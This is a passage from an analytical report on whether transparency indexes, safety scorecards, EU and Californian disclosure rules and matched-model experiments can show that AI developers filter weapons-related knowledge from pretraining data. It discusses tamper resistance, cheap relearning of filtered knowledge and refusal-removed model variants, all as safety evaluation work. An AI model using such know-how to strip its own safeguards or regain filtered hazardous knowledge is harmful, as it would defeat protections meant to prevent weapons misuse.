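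## Safety scorecards and legally required data summaries

Safety scorecards grade what companies do about the dangers of their models, and European law requires developers to publish facts about their training data. Either could plausibly cover hazard filtering, which the openness ratings leave out.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. The index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The institute gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then read the evidence for the domains they know about and gave each company a letter grade per domain. A company's overall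 grade is the average of its six domain grades.

The experts don't mark each indicator separately and can weigh the indicators as they see fit, so readers can't trace a D+ from this panel to a particular practice the way they can trace an FMTI score to particular disclosures.

| Company | FMTI, 2025 (of 100) | AI Safety Index, July 2026 (of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ (2.66) |
| Google | 41 | C (2.01) |
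| OpenAI | 35 | C (2.28) |
| DeepSeek | 32 | F (0.47) |
| Meta | 31 | D+ (1.32) |
| Alibaba | 26 | D- (0.87) |
| Mistral | 18 | F (0.33) |

Mistral failed five of the six domains and DeepSeek failed four. Meta's best grade was a C- for its safety framework, and Alibaba's was a C- for current harms.

The two indexes put these seven companies in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). That is partly because both reward disclosure. The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on what companies publish, assumes it is true, and concedes that it struggles to tell poor practices from poor transparency. Ten of the indicators in its AI Safety Index are about information sharing. The comparison also leaves out IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which Wan and colleagues put in a top group of their own on the FMTI. The AI Safety Index does not grade them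 because it concentrates on companies with the most capable models.

DeepSeek's rank among the four open-weight developers changes the most, from first in the FMTI to third by safety grade. It is also the only one of the four with FMTI points for data processing, and those points had no visible effect on its safety grade.

### Safeguards that survive release

Neither the titles and summaries of the 37 indicators nor the institute's recommendations to the nine companies mention filtering pretraining data. The closest indicator is "Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning", which covers "protections that prevent fine-tuning from disabling important safety mechanisms or filters". These filters seem to be the ones that screen user prompts and model answers. The institute notes that people who have the weights can potentially disable all protections "unless tamper-resistant controls are in place".

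A hazard filter would fit this indicator, since O'Brien and colleagues developed theirs to make a model hard to tamper with. The institute records "No tamper-resistant safeguards" for DeepSeek's V4, Mistral Large 3, Alibaba's open Qwen models and Meta's Llama 4. The entries cite download pages, so this probably means that the companies don't claim such safeguards, rather than that someone tried to remove them. OpenAI says it used a hazard filter on its open-weight gpt-oss models, but its entry lists the models without mentioning the filter, so the company got no recorded credit for it on the only indicator where it fits.

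The index does include a test on dangerous biology. In the Virology Capabilities Test, experts picked out questions that a model ought to refuse because the answers could help someone cause harm. DeepSeek's and Mistral's models refused none of them, and Alibaba's refused about one in 200. (The institute describes the figures as refusal rates, but it averages them into a score where lower is better, so they must be the share of questions a model did *not* refuse.)

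Alibaba's model nevertheless had the highest score of the eight models tested on HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark that covers violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. A model trained to refuse abusive requests can evidently still discuss hazardous virology. Toxicity filters and hazard filters differ in much the same way.

Refusals are poor evidence about filtering. A model can refuse a question it could answer correctly. A model that never learned the virology might attempt every question and get them all wrong, and a refusal test would give it the same poor score as a model that got them all right. Someone checking for a hazard filter would have to grade the answers for correctness.

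Artificial Analysis launched a newer scorecard on 1 December in *Toward a safer future* (2026). It combines four public tests with one of the company's own to measure how reliably models refuse harmful requests, including under common adversarial techniques, while still answering harmless ones. It has the same limitation because it measures behaviour and has no component on training data.

Many open models from China lack even published safety test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match a published safety result to 31 of them, and only nine had one by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run tests privately.

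### The European summary of training content

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, a category that includes most large language models, to publish a summary of what they trained on. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, but they must still publish this summary using the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025), a six-page form in three sections.

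The first section identifies the developer and the model and gives the types and amount of data. For text, the developer ticks one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The top of the middle range is ten thousand times the bottom. The think tank Open Future had proposed requiring precise figures, and its paper *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the Commission for settling for approximate ranges.

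The second section covers public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, data from users, synthetic data, and any other sources. The third covers only two aspects of processing: how developers respect limits that copyright holders place on text and data mining, and how they remove illegal content. A narrative description of how they remove illegal content is enough, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*.

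Most hazardous knowledge is legal, so the form mostly doesn't cover it. A developer doesn't have to state whether it removed the review article about airborne bird flu, because anyone may lawfully publish and read it. But a bomb recipe from an extremist channel could count as illegal content, because EU rules on terrorist content online cover instructions for making weapons when someone spreads them to further terrorism. The rules exempt material published for education or research, which would include the journal article.

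The section on sources doesn't cover hazard filtering either. Under the template's definition, filtering an existing dataset doesn't create a new one that needs its own entry. A developer that removed everything about pathogens from Common Crawl pages would still list only Common Crawl.

A developer could voluntarily mention a hazard filter in its summary, since every section has room for extra information, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Swiss AI Initiative (2026), the group of research institutions behind the fully open Apertus models, did something similar in its summary for Apertus 1.5. It states that it filtered the data to honour website owners' opt-outs, remove personal information and toxic content, and stop the model memorising passages word for word. It doesn't list a filter for hazards.

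The gap follows from the law's purpose. The Commission wants the summaries to help people enforce their rights, above all copyright holders who suspect that a developer has used their work. A list of data sources is much more useful to them than a list of what the developer removed.

### What regulators receive in private

The Act deals with weapons elsewhere, largely out of public view. Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that companies can sign and use to show that they comply with the Act. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and on safety, lead companies to prepare documents for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

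Under the transparency chapter, developers fill in a documentation form and give it to the AI Office on request. The form has fields for how they curated their data and for any measures to detect unsuitable sources, such as those containing illegal content or abuse imagery. A hazard filter would fit under curation. However, developers of free, open-source models don't have to keep this form unless the model poses a "systemic risk", so most small open-weight models may not have one.

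The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Developers must assess, among other things, whether the model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must choose safeguards that withstand attacks, including fine-tuning, and report on their assessments and safeguards to the AI Office. The Code gives filtering the training data as one example of a safeguard.

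This rule comes closer to a question about hazard filtering than any of the other rules or scorecards. It doesn't require filtering, because developers can rely on other safeguards, though the mention of fine-tuning should make it harder for a company that releases weights to do so. The public sees at most a summary of the report, with the sensitive parts removed.

Confidential reporting answers one objection to disclosure, since a developer can describe its filter to a regulator without helping an attacker find the documents it removed. But the report is still the company's own account. The AI Office could have that account checked by using its power to commission independent evaluations with access to source code. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this as one of the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over advanced AI. An evaluator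 with that access could rerun the filter and test the finished model, roughly as the auditor of the invented company Larkfield did.

Mistral, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, but Meta refused. Meta must still comply with the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

### California's broader wording

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training datasets on their websites. The summary must include the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. Developers must also state whether they cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the data, and for what purpose.

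The last requirement is broader than anything in the European summary. Its plain wording covers a developer that deletes virology papers so that its model can't help with weapons, even though the papers are legal, because the developer has modified its data for a purpose. But the summary only has to be high-level, so a company could probably comply by writing that it cleans its data "for quality and safety", which is as vague as Alibaba's "high-risk data". A developer without a hazard filter doesn't have to say so, and the law sets no penalty of its own.

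*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that data-transparency policies often miss their aims because policymakers pay too little attention to research on which disclosures work. Co-authors Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani also work on the FMTI. The paper compares these policies to nutrition labels. Shoppers with high blood pressure can check a label for salt, but neither the European nor the Californian form has a line for hazardous knowledge.

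### Who has published a summary

The European duty to publish training data summaries began on 2 August 2025, and for months the largest developers appeared to ignore it. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report that a search in January 2026 found four summaries, for models from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image company Bria AI. They also assessed a similar but much sparser document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They found nothing from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

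Two of the three researchers work at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, which has continued to count published summaries. In the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, dated 7 August 2026, MiniMax was the only Chinese company with a summary. The lab's running list in *GPAI Training Transparency* has since grown to 80 summaries, with another 46 models that the lab believes should have one.

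The lab grades each summary on up to 242 points, such as whether the developer gives a contact address or names its crawler. The assessors score each point 0, 0.5 or 1, weight it by importance, and combine the results into two grades, one for transparency (whether the information is clear and complete) and one for usefulness (whether readers can find, understand and act on it). In the original study, one person scored the summaries and another checked the scores, a weaker safeguard than the FMTI's two independent raters. Only 17 of the 242 points concern data processing, and AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings* gives separate results for them.

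| Developer | Summaries found | Transparency, usefulness | Transparency of the processing section | FMTI data points, 2025 (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus (first version) | A, A+ | 100% | Not scored |
| Hugging Face | SmolLM3-3B | B+, B+ | 92% | Not scored |
| Mistral | Five, including Large 3 | C, C | 100% | 0 |
| Meta | Three, for its Muse models | C, D+ | 66% | 5 |
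| DeepSeek | V4 | D+, D+ | 100% | 5 |
| IBM | None, with four Granite models listed as missing | – | – | 20 |

Alibaba and AI2 don't appear on the list of published summaries or the list of missing ones. Their absence isn't evidence that they have complied, and in August the lab named Alibaba among the Chinese companies without a summary.

Mistral earned no points for data in the FMTI but has filled in the European form five times, whereas IBM earned every data point, yet the lab can't find a summary for Granite 4.0, 4.1 or 4.2. IBM has still told the public far more about its data than Mistral has, so the missing forms are little evidence of secrecy. The lab also calls its list preliminary and found some other companies' summaries only by accident, so it may have missed IBM's. Even so, a high FMTI score evidently doesn't guarantee that a developer has published the legally required summary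 where people can find it.

Mistral and DeepSeek both get 100% for transparency in a section on data processing, but that section covers only copyright opt-outs and illegal content. A developer can therefore get full marks without mentioning quality, toxicity or hazard filters.

Some companies are vague even about illegal content, which the form requires them to address. The AI Accountability Lab criticizes Microsoft for saying it "may use" certain measures to filter illegal content, and xAI for not mentioning the removal of child sexual abuse material. Developers who are vague when an answer is required seem unlikely to volunteer precise information about hazards.

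The summaries the lab has not found include the one for gpt-oss, the open-weight model on which OpenAI says it used a hazard filter. OpenAI has published summaries for several of its closed models.

Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models they released before August 2025, including Llama 4, R1, Qwen 3, Granite 3.3, Jamba 1.6 and Medium 3, all of which the FMTI scored in 2025. This extension can affect newer models too. In its summary for Ministral 3 8B, Mistral (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and lists Mistral Small 3.1, from March 2025, as a model that Ministral depends on. Ministral may have inherited knowledge from that older model, whose own summary isn't due until August 2027.

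### Enforcement in late 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had been very cooperative before then and now expects companies to have their documents ready. According to the AI Accountability Lab, the office is also investigating whether companies have complied with the duty to publish summaries.

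These investigations can establish whether a summary exists and is filled in properly, but they are less likely to establish whether it is true because, according to Mondaq, the Commission does not plan to audit the training data itself. The Commission can act on complaints and on alerts from a panel of independent scientists, and the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers. An employee who knew that a filter had never run could report it there. That report would matter most if the company had told the AI Office it relied on the filter, which the public summary doesn't require.

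## What experiments and searches of published data can show about hazard filtering

An evaluator with full access to a developer's training data would still need to know what to look for. A filter can run on every document and still miss most of what it should catch. Testing the model alone isn't enough either, because it may lack knowledge of virology for reasons unrelated to filtering. To be confident that filtering worked, an evaluator therefore needs evidence about both the data and the finished model.

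| What an outsider needs to know | Evidence that would settle it | What earns FMTI data points in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the filter should remove | A written definition, with example documents | A general purpose, such as "removes toxic data" |
| Whether it ran on all the training data | The data itself, or an auditor's rerun of the filter | Naming a third party that has access to the data |
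| How much it missed | An error rate on real documents that experts have labelled | Nothing |
| Whether the model knows less as a result | A comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the filter | Nothing |
| Whether the model stays ignorant once people have the weights | The amount of further training that restores the knowledge | Nothing |

IBM's perfect data score is based on the kind of evidence in the last column. IBM's answers do not show whether Granite can explain the virology article about airborne bird flu.

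Comparing matched models is expensive because the developer has to train the model twice. Checking that a filter ran may eventually become easier. Casper and colleagues describe "proof of training", a set of cryptographic methods that could let a developer prove it had left out a certain type of data without showing anyone the dataset. These methods currently take far too much computing for models with billions of parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and trillions of pieces of data. A proof would also show only that the developer had left out data matching its own definition, which might not cover everything hazardous.

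### Matched models with and without a filter

*Deep Ignorance* comes closest to supplying all this evidence. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models of the same design from scratch. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion from a mix with more scientific and instructional material. For the models trained on filtered data, a little of the remaining text was used more than once so that every model trained on the same amount.

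The strict keyword filter removed 8.42% of documents in the first stage and 9.36% in the second. A lighter version filtered the first stage the same way, but in the second it passed the flagged documents to a classifier and removed 4.96%.

The team measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology that is fairly harmless itself but related to bioweapons. One of its sample questions covers the subject of the virology article. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team made two harder versions. One leaves out every question that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In the other, the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them.

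The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to rate each answer separately. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model, but not as badly as models treated with a technique that suppresses knowledge after training. Filtering caused no noticeable loss in reading comprehension, common sense or knowledge of subjects outside biology. The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related biology, more than ten times as much as the post-training safeguards withstood.

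O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their models handle only text and have no chat training. The models are also weaker than other open models of their size, because the team stopped training once the unfiltered one passed 50% on the public test. The researchers also expect that someone could find a more effective attack than the ones they tried.

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) tested the same models. They argue that missing information doesn't guarantee slow relearning, because the filtered models' apparent advantage can disappear under different test conditions. This dispute over how long the effect of filtering lasts doesn't affect the finding that the filtered models had less hazardous knowledge when the team released them.

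Anthropic ran a similar experiment with a broader filter, for knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that the filter lowered a medium-sized model's accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because the model's accuracy fell from 8.7 to 5.8 points above random guessing. Performance on general knowledge, ordinary science and code did not drop significantly. But the unfiltered model was already close to guessing, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the filter would affect a model that knew the material well.

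The experiment also shows that a developer could truthfully publish an excellent error rate for a filter that doesn't lower a model's score on weapons questions. Chen and colleagues compared several ways of detecting dangerous documents, using a measure on which 1 is perfect. A large Claude model with written instructions scored 0.96, and a small model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run on the whole dataset, so the team used it as a second check after the small one. The model trained on data from this combined filter had a slightly higher score on the weapons questions, not a lower one. Chen and colleagues suspect that the test documents, which a language model had written, were too different from real web pages.

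### Larger models and other subjects

Commercial models are much larger than most of those in these experiments, so it matters whether filtering still works as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Filtering was more effective in larger models. When they removed medical documents, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. When they removed individual medical words and phrases instead, the fraction fell to about 1/7,000.

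The two methods differ greatly, but a developer using either could truthfully say "We filter medical text." A brief answer on the FMTI's form might not show which one it used.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, also found that filtering had a larger effect in larger models. Their models learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and the filter removed viral proteins. In the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, filtering made predictions about mutations in viral proteins noticeably less accurate and left other predictions almost unchanged.

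Most of the effect came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. For the family that includes influenza, the correlation between the model's predictions and laboratory results fell by only 0.018, compared with an average of 0.124 across the viral tests. A developer that reported only the average would mislead someone worried about bird flu.

Maiwald and colleagues also found that restoring the performance lost to filtering cost about $80 in computing, even for their largest model. They estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for someone who already had a suitable dataset. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' suggestion that the data would be the expensive part of an attack.

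Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make relearning harder by combining a filter with training that suppresses the unwanted knowledge. In a 1-billion-parameter model, with medicine again standing in for hazardous knowledge, relearning took more than 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. The result is promising, but it comes from a small model and a harmless subject.

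Filtering may also leave a model with more hazardous knowledge than its developer intended. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model that learns from DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) still reports signs that the model had learned something about what makes influenza viruses virulent. The paper compared Evo 2 with a general-purpose Llama model. Without a version of Evo 2 trained on the missing genomes, nobody can tell how much the exclusion achieved.

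The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. The experiments show fairly convincingly that a hazard filter can reduce a model's dangerous knowledge. But the size of the effect depended on the detection method, the model and even the family of virus, so a developer's statement that it has a filter doesn't show how much the filter reduced that knowledge.

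### The filter in OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the company filtered harmful content from the pretraining data of these open-weight models, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o. This claim is unusually clear because it explicitly describes a hazard filter, unlike Alibaba's claim about filtering "high-risk data".

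OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes the original filters in a single sentence, which also covers child sexual abuse material, hateful content and violence. The sentence says that OpenAI used its moderation tool and safety classifiers. Neither passage defines what counts as CBRN material, and neither reports how much was removed or an error rate.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets by about half. To test the effect, they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability without the same cut. If the cut had reduced gpt-oss's biology knowledge, the model should have done worse on biology than its general ability would predict. It did not, and they concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

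OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a disappointing result about its own safeguard. But the comparison is a weak test of the CBRN filters, because the difference Wallace and colleagues describe is the cut to the biology datasets. If o4-mini's data went through the same CBRN filters, the comparison can't show what those filters did. The two models may also differ in many other ways, whereas O'Brien and colleagues kept their models as similar as they could apart from the filter.

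Other organisations have tested the finished model. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a different open model, gives these results for WMDP's biology and chemistry questions:

| Model | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 76.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 65.9% |
| Code World Model | 78.1% | 64.6% |

The margins of error are about 2 points for biology and 4 for chemistry, so gpt-oss scores about the same as Llama 4, whose developer gave no precise details of its filtering. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, versions of gpt-oss that OpenAI had made as capable as possible in biology scored about the same as OpenAI's closed o3 model.

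These results show that gpt-oss doesn't lack knowledge of this kind of biology the way the *Deep Ignorance* models do, though someone who read only the model card might have expected it to. They don't prove that the filter failed, because WMDP uses relatively harmless questions and OpenAI may have targeted a narrower set of more dangerous documents. A model that reasons well can also work out some answers or use clues in the choices.

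### Searching published data

If a developer publishes its training data, outsiders can search it directly instead of inferring its contents from the model's answers. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that AI2 built to do this. A user asks an OLMo model a question, and the tool finds passages in the answer that also appear word for word in the training data. For the largest OLMo 2 model, it searches all 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) in a few seconds.

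The tool is fast because AI2 has sorted the text in advance, much as a dictionary sorts words, so the computer can go almost straight to a phrase. But it finds only exact matches. Liu and colleagues also warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. The model could have learned the same fact from a paraphrase, which the tool would not find.

Searching for dangerous topics requires a more flexible tool. In *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) built a search index that allows for variant spellings and combinations of terms. It covers 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens used to train Apertus, the fully open Swiss model. They used it to look for slurs and obscenities in several languages, and for 17 terms connected with chemical weapons and explosives.

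This shows that outsiders can search for hazards in a dataset of nearly commercial scale. But some of the 17 terms are common industrial chemicals, and counting them doesn't distinguish a factory safety notice from instructions for making a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues' data gives a rough idea of how much keywords overstate the problem. Their classifier cleared nearly half of the documents that keywords had flagged in the data for the second stage of training.

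The same experiment gives the best indication of what is in AI2's data. About one web document in twelve contained enough of the keywords for the strict filter to remove it. Olmo 3's data also comes largely from the web, in a mix that AI2 chose to favour science, and AI2 describes no hazard filter. The data almost certainly contains many documents that O'Brien and colleagues would have removed, though most are probably harmless. AI2's data and the filtering code are both public, so anyone with enough computing power could check, but nobody appears to have published the result.

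### Why finding nothing proves little

Suppose a search catches 60% of dangerous documents, and a dataset contains five of them. If the search missed each document independently of the others, the chance of missing all five would be 0.4⁵, or about 1%. An empty result would then be strong evidence that the dataset was clean.

In practice, a search's misses aren't independent, because it tends to miss documents for the same reason, such as a language it doesn't cover or a name that isn't on its list. If the search terms are in English and all five documents are in Russian, the search will probably miss every one, however well it did in its makers' tests on English text.

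Dangerous knowledge may also be scattered in fragments across many documents. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from short French phrases in English web pages. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether models can piece together dangerous capabilities from individually harmless text. Even if a search of the Apertus index found nothing, 43% of the training tokens would remain unchecked because the index doesn't cover them.

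Searching published data is better for exposing a bad hazard filter than for confirming a good one, because a single set of weapon instructions in the final dataset proves that the filter missed it or that there was no filter. Publishing the data still gives a developer a reason to filter carefully, since someone could find such a document.

If the data is private, outsiders can only test the model, and they can't tell from a test why it lacks some knowledge. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that neither the new Apertus models nor versions with their refusals removed gave useful help with military or other dual-use knowledge in the developers' own test cases. Yet the Swiss AI Initiative's summary of the training data lists no hazard filter. The models may not be capable enough, or there may have been too few test cases. Conversely, OpenAI's gpt-oss scores high on dual-use biology, although OpenAI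 says it filtered the training data for hazards.

### How often developers describe a filter

Casper and colleagues surveyed the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of open-weight language models released in 2025, one from each of the ten most downloaded developers. They recorded how much each developer wrote about curating its training data for safety.

| Length of the description | Model families |
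|---|---|
| A dedicated section | IBM's Granite 3.3 |
| A paragraph | OpenAI's gpt-oss, NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano, Microsoft's Phi-4 |
| One to three sentences | Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3 |
| No mention | DeepSeek-R1, LG's EXAONE Deep, LLaDA-8B, Z.ai's GLM-4.5 |

Six of the ten developers mention hazard filtering, but the survey deliberately measures the length of what they wrote, not its substance. Casper and colleagues note that some of the passages concern later stages of training rather than pretraining. IBM ranks first, above OpenAI, although OpenAI claims to have removed weapons knowledge and IBM does not. The survey therefore doesn't show how many of the ten have a hazard filter, and the number could be much smaller than six.

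According to O'Brien and colleagues, several leading developers of open and closed models had mentioned filtering harmful material from pretraining data by August 2025. None had given precise details of what it removed, how, how much, or how it judged the result.

The vague wording has continued. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes "pretraining data filtering for harmful content", but the categories it names are personal data and sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" material. It says that detection tailored to individual harms will come later, which suggests that Beam's developers had not yet built a separate filter for weapons knowledge.

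### Four cases

If openness about data were a good sign of hazard filtering, the developers that disclose the most would also be the ones that filter for hazards and can show it. Four examples are enough to test whether openness and filtering always occur together.

| Model | What the developer discloses about the data | What it claims about hazards | What outsiders have tested |
|---|---|---|---|
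| AI2's Olmo 3 | The full dataset, the code and each filtering step | No hazard filter stated | Anyone can search the data, but there is no known search for hazards |
| IBM's Granite 3.3 | Detailed descriptions that earned all 20 FMTI data points, and some of the data | Filters for toxicity and malware, but none stated for weapons | An auditor reviewed IBM's AI management, and no hazard test is known |
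| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | Very little about sources | A CBRN filter, and about half as much data from several biology datasets | Scores level with Llama 4 on WMDP's biology questions |
| *Deep Ignorance* models | The starting data and the filtering code, but not the filtered dataset | A biology filter, with the share of documents removed and its measured effect | Rosati and colleagues tested the weights and dispute how long the ignorance lasts |

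A developer can publish its training data without stating a hazard filter, as with Olmo 3, or state a filter without publishing the data, as with gpt-oss. The *Deep Ignorance* models show that a developer can filter for hazards and still be open about nearly everything, so a filter doesn't have to be secret to work.

Outsiders know the most about the filter in the *Deep Ignorance* models, because the team published the code, the weights and an unfiltered model to compare with the filtered ones. The team had an advantage over a company because it built the models to study filtering and did not need them to compete with other models.

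The four cases can't show whether open developers are generally more or less likely to filter. They were chosen to include one for each combination of more or less open data and a stated or unstated hazard filter, so a correlation calculated from them would be exactly zero.

Four cases are also so few that one mistake could change the conclusion. IBM could conceivably have an unreported hazard filter, which would lower the correlation between openness and filtering from 0 to about −0.6. OpenAI's filter could conceivably have removed almost nothing, and counting it as no filter would raise the correlation from 0 to about +0.6.

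The FMTI can't supply the missing evidence. It has never scored AI2 or the *Deep Ignorance* team, and OpenAI's 2025 score is for a different model. Of the ten model families that Casper and colleagues surveyed, Granite 3.3, R1 and Qwen3 were also flagship models in the 2025 FMTI, but none has a clearly stated hazard filter, so there is no variation in filtering to compare with their scores.

A proper test would cover every open-weight release above a certain number of downloads and record separately what data the developer published, what filter it claimed to use and what the filter did. Recording the first two would take a few weeks of reading. The third would require a matched comparison or an audit for each model, and developers would have to cooperate.
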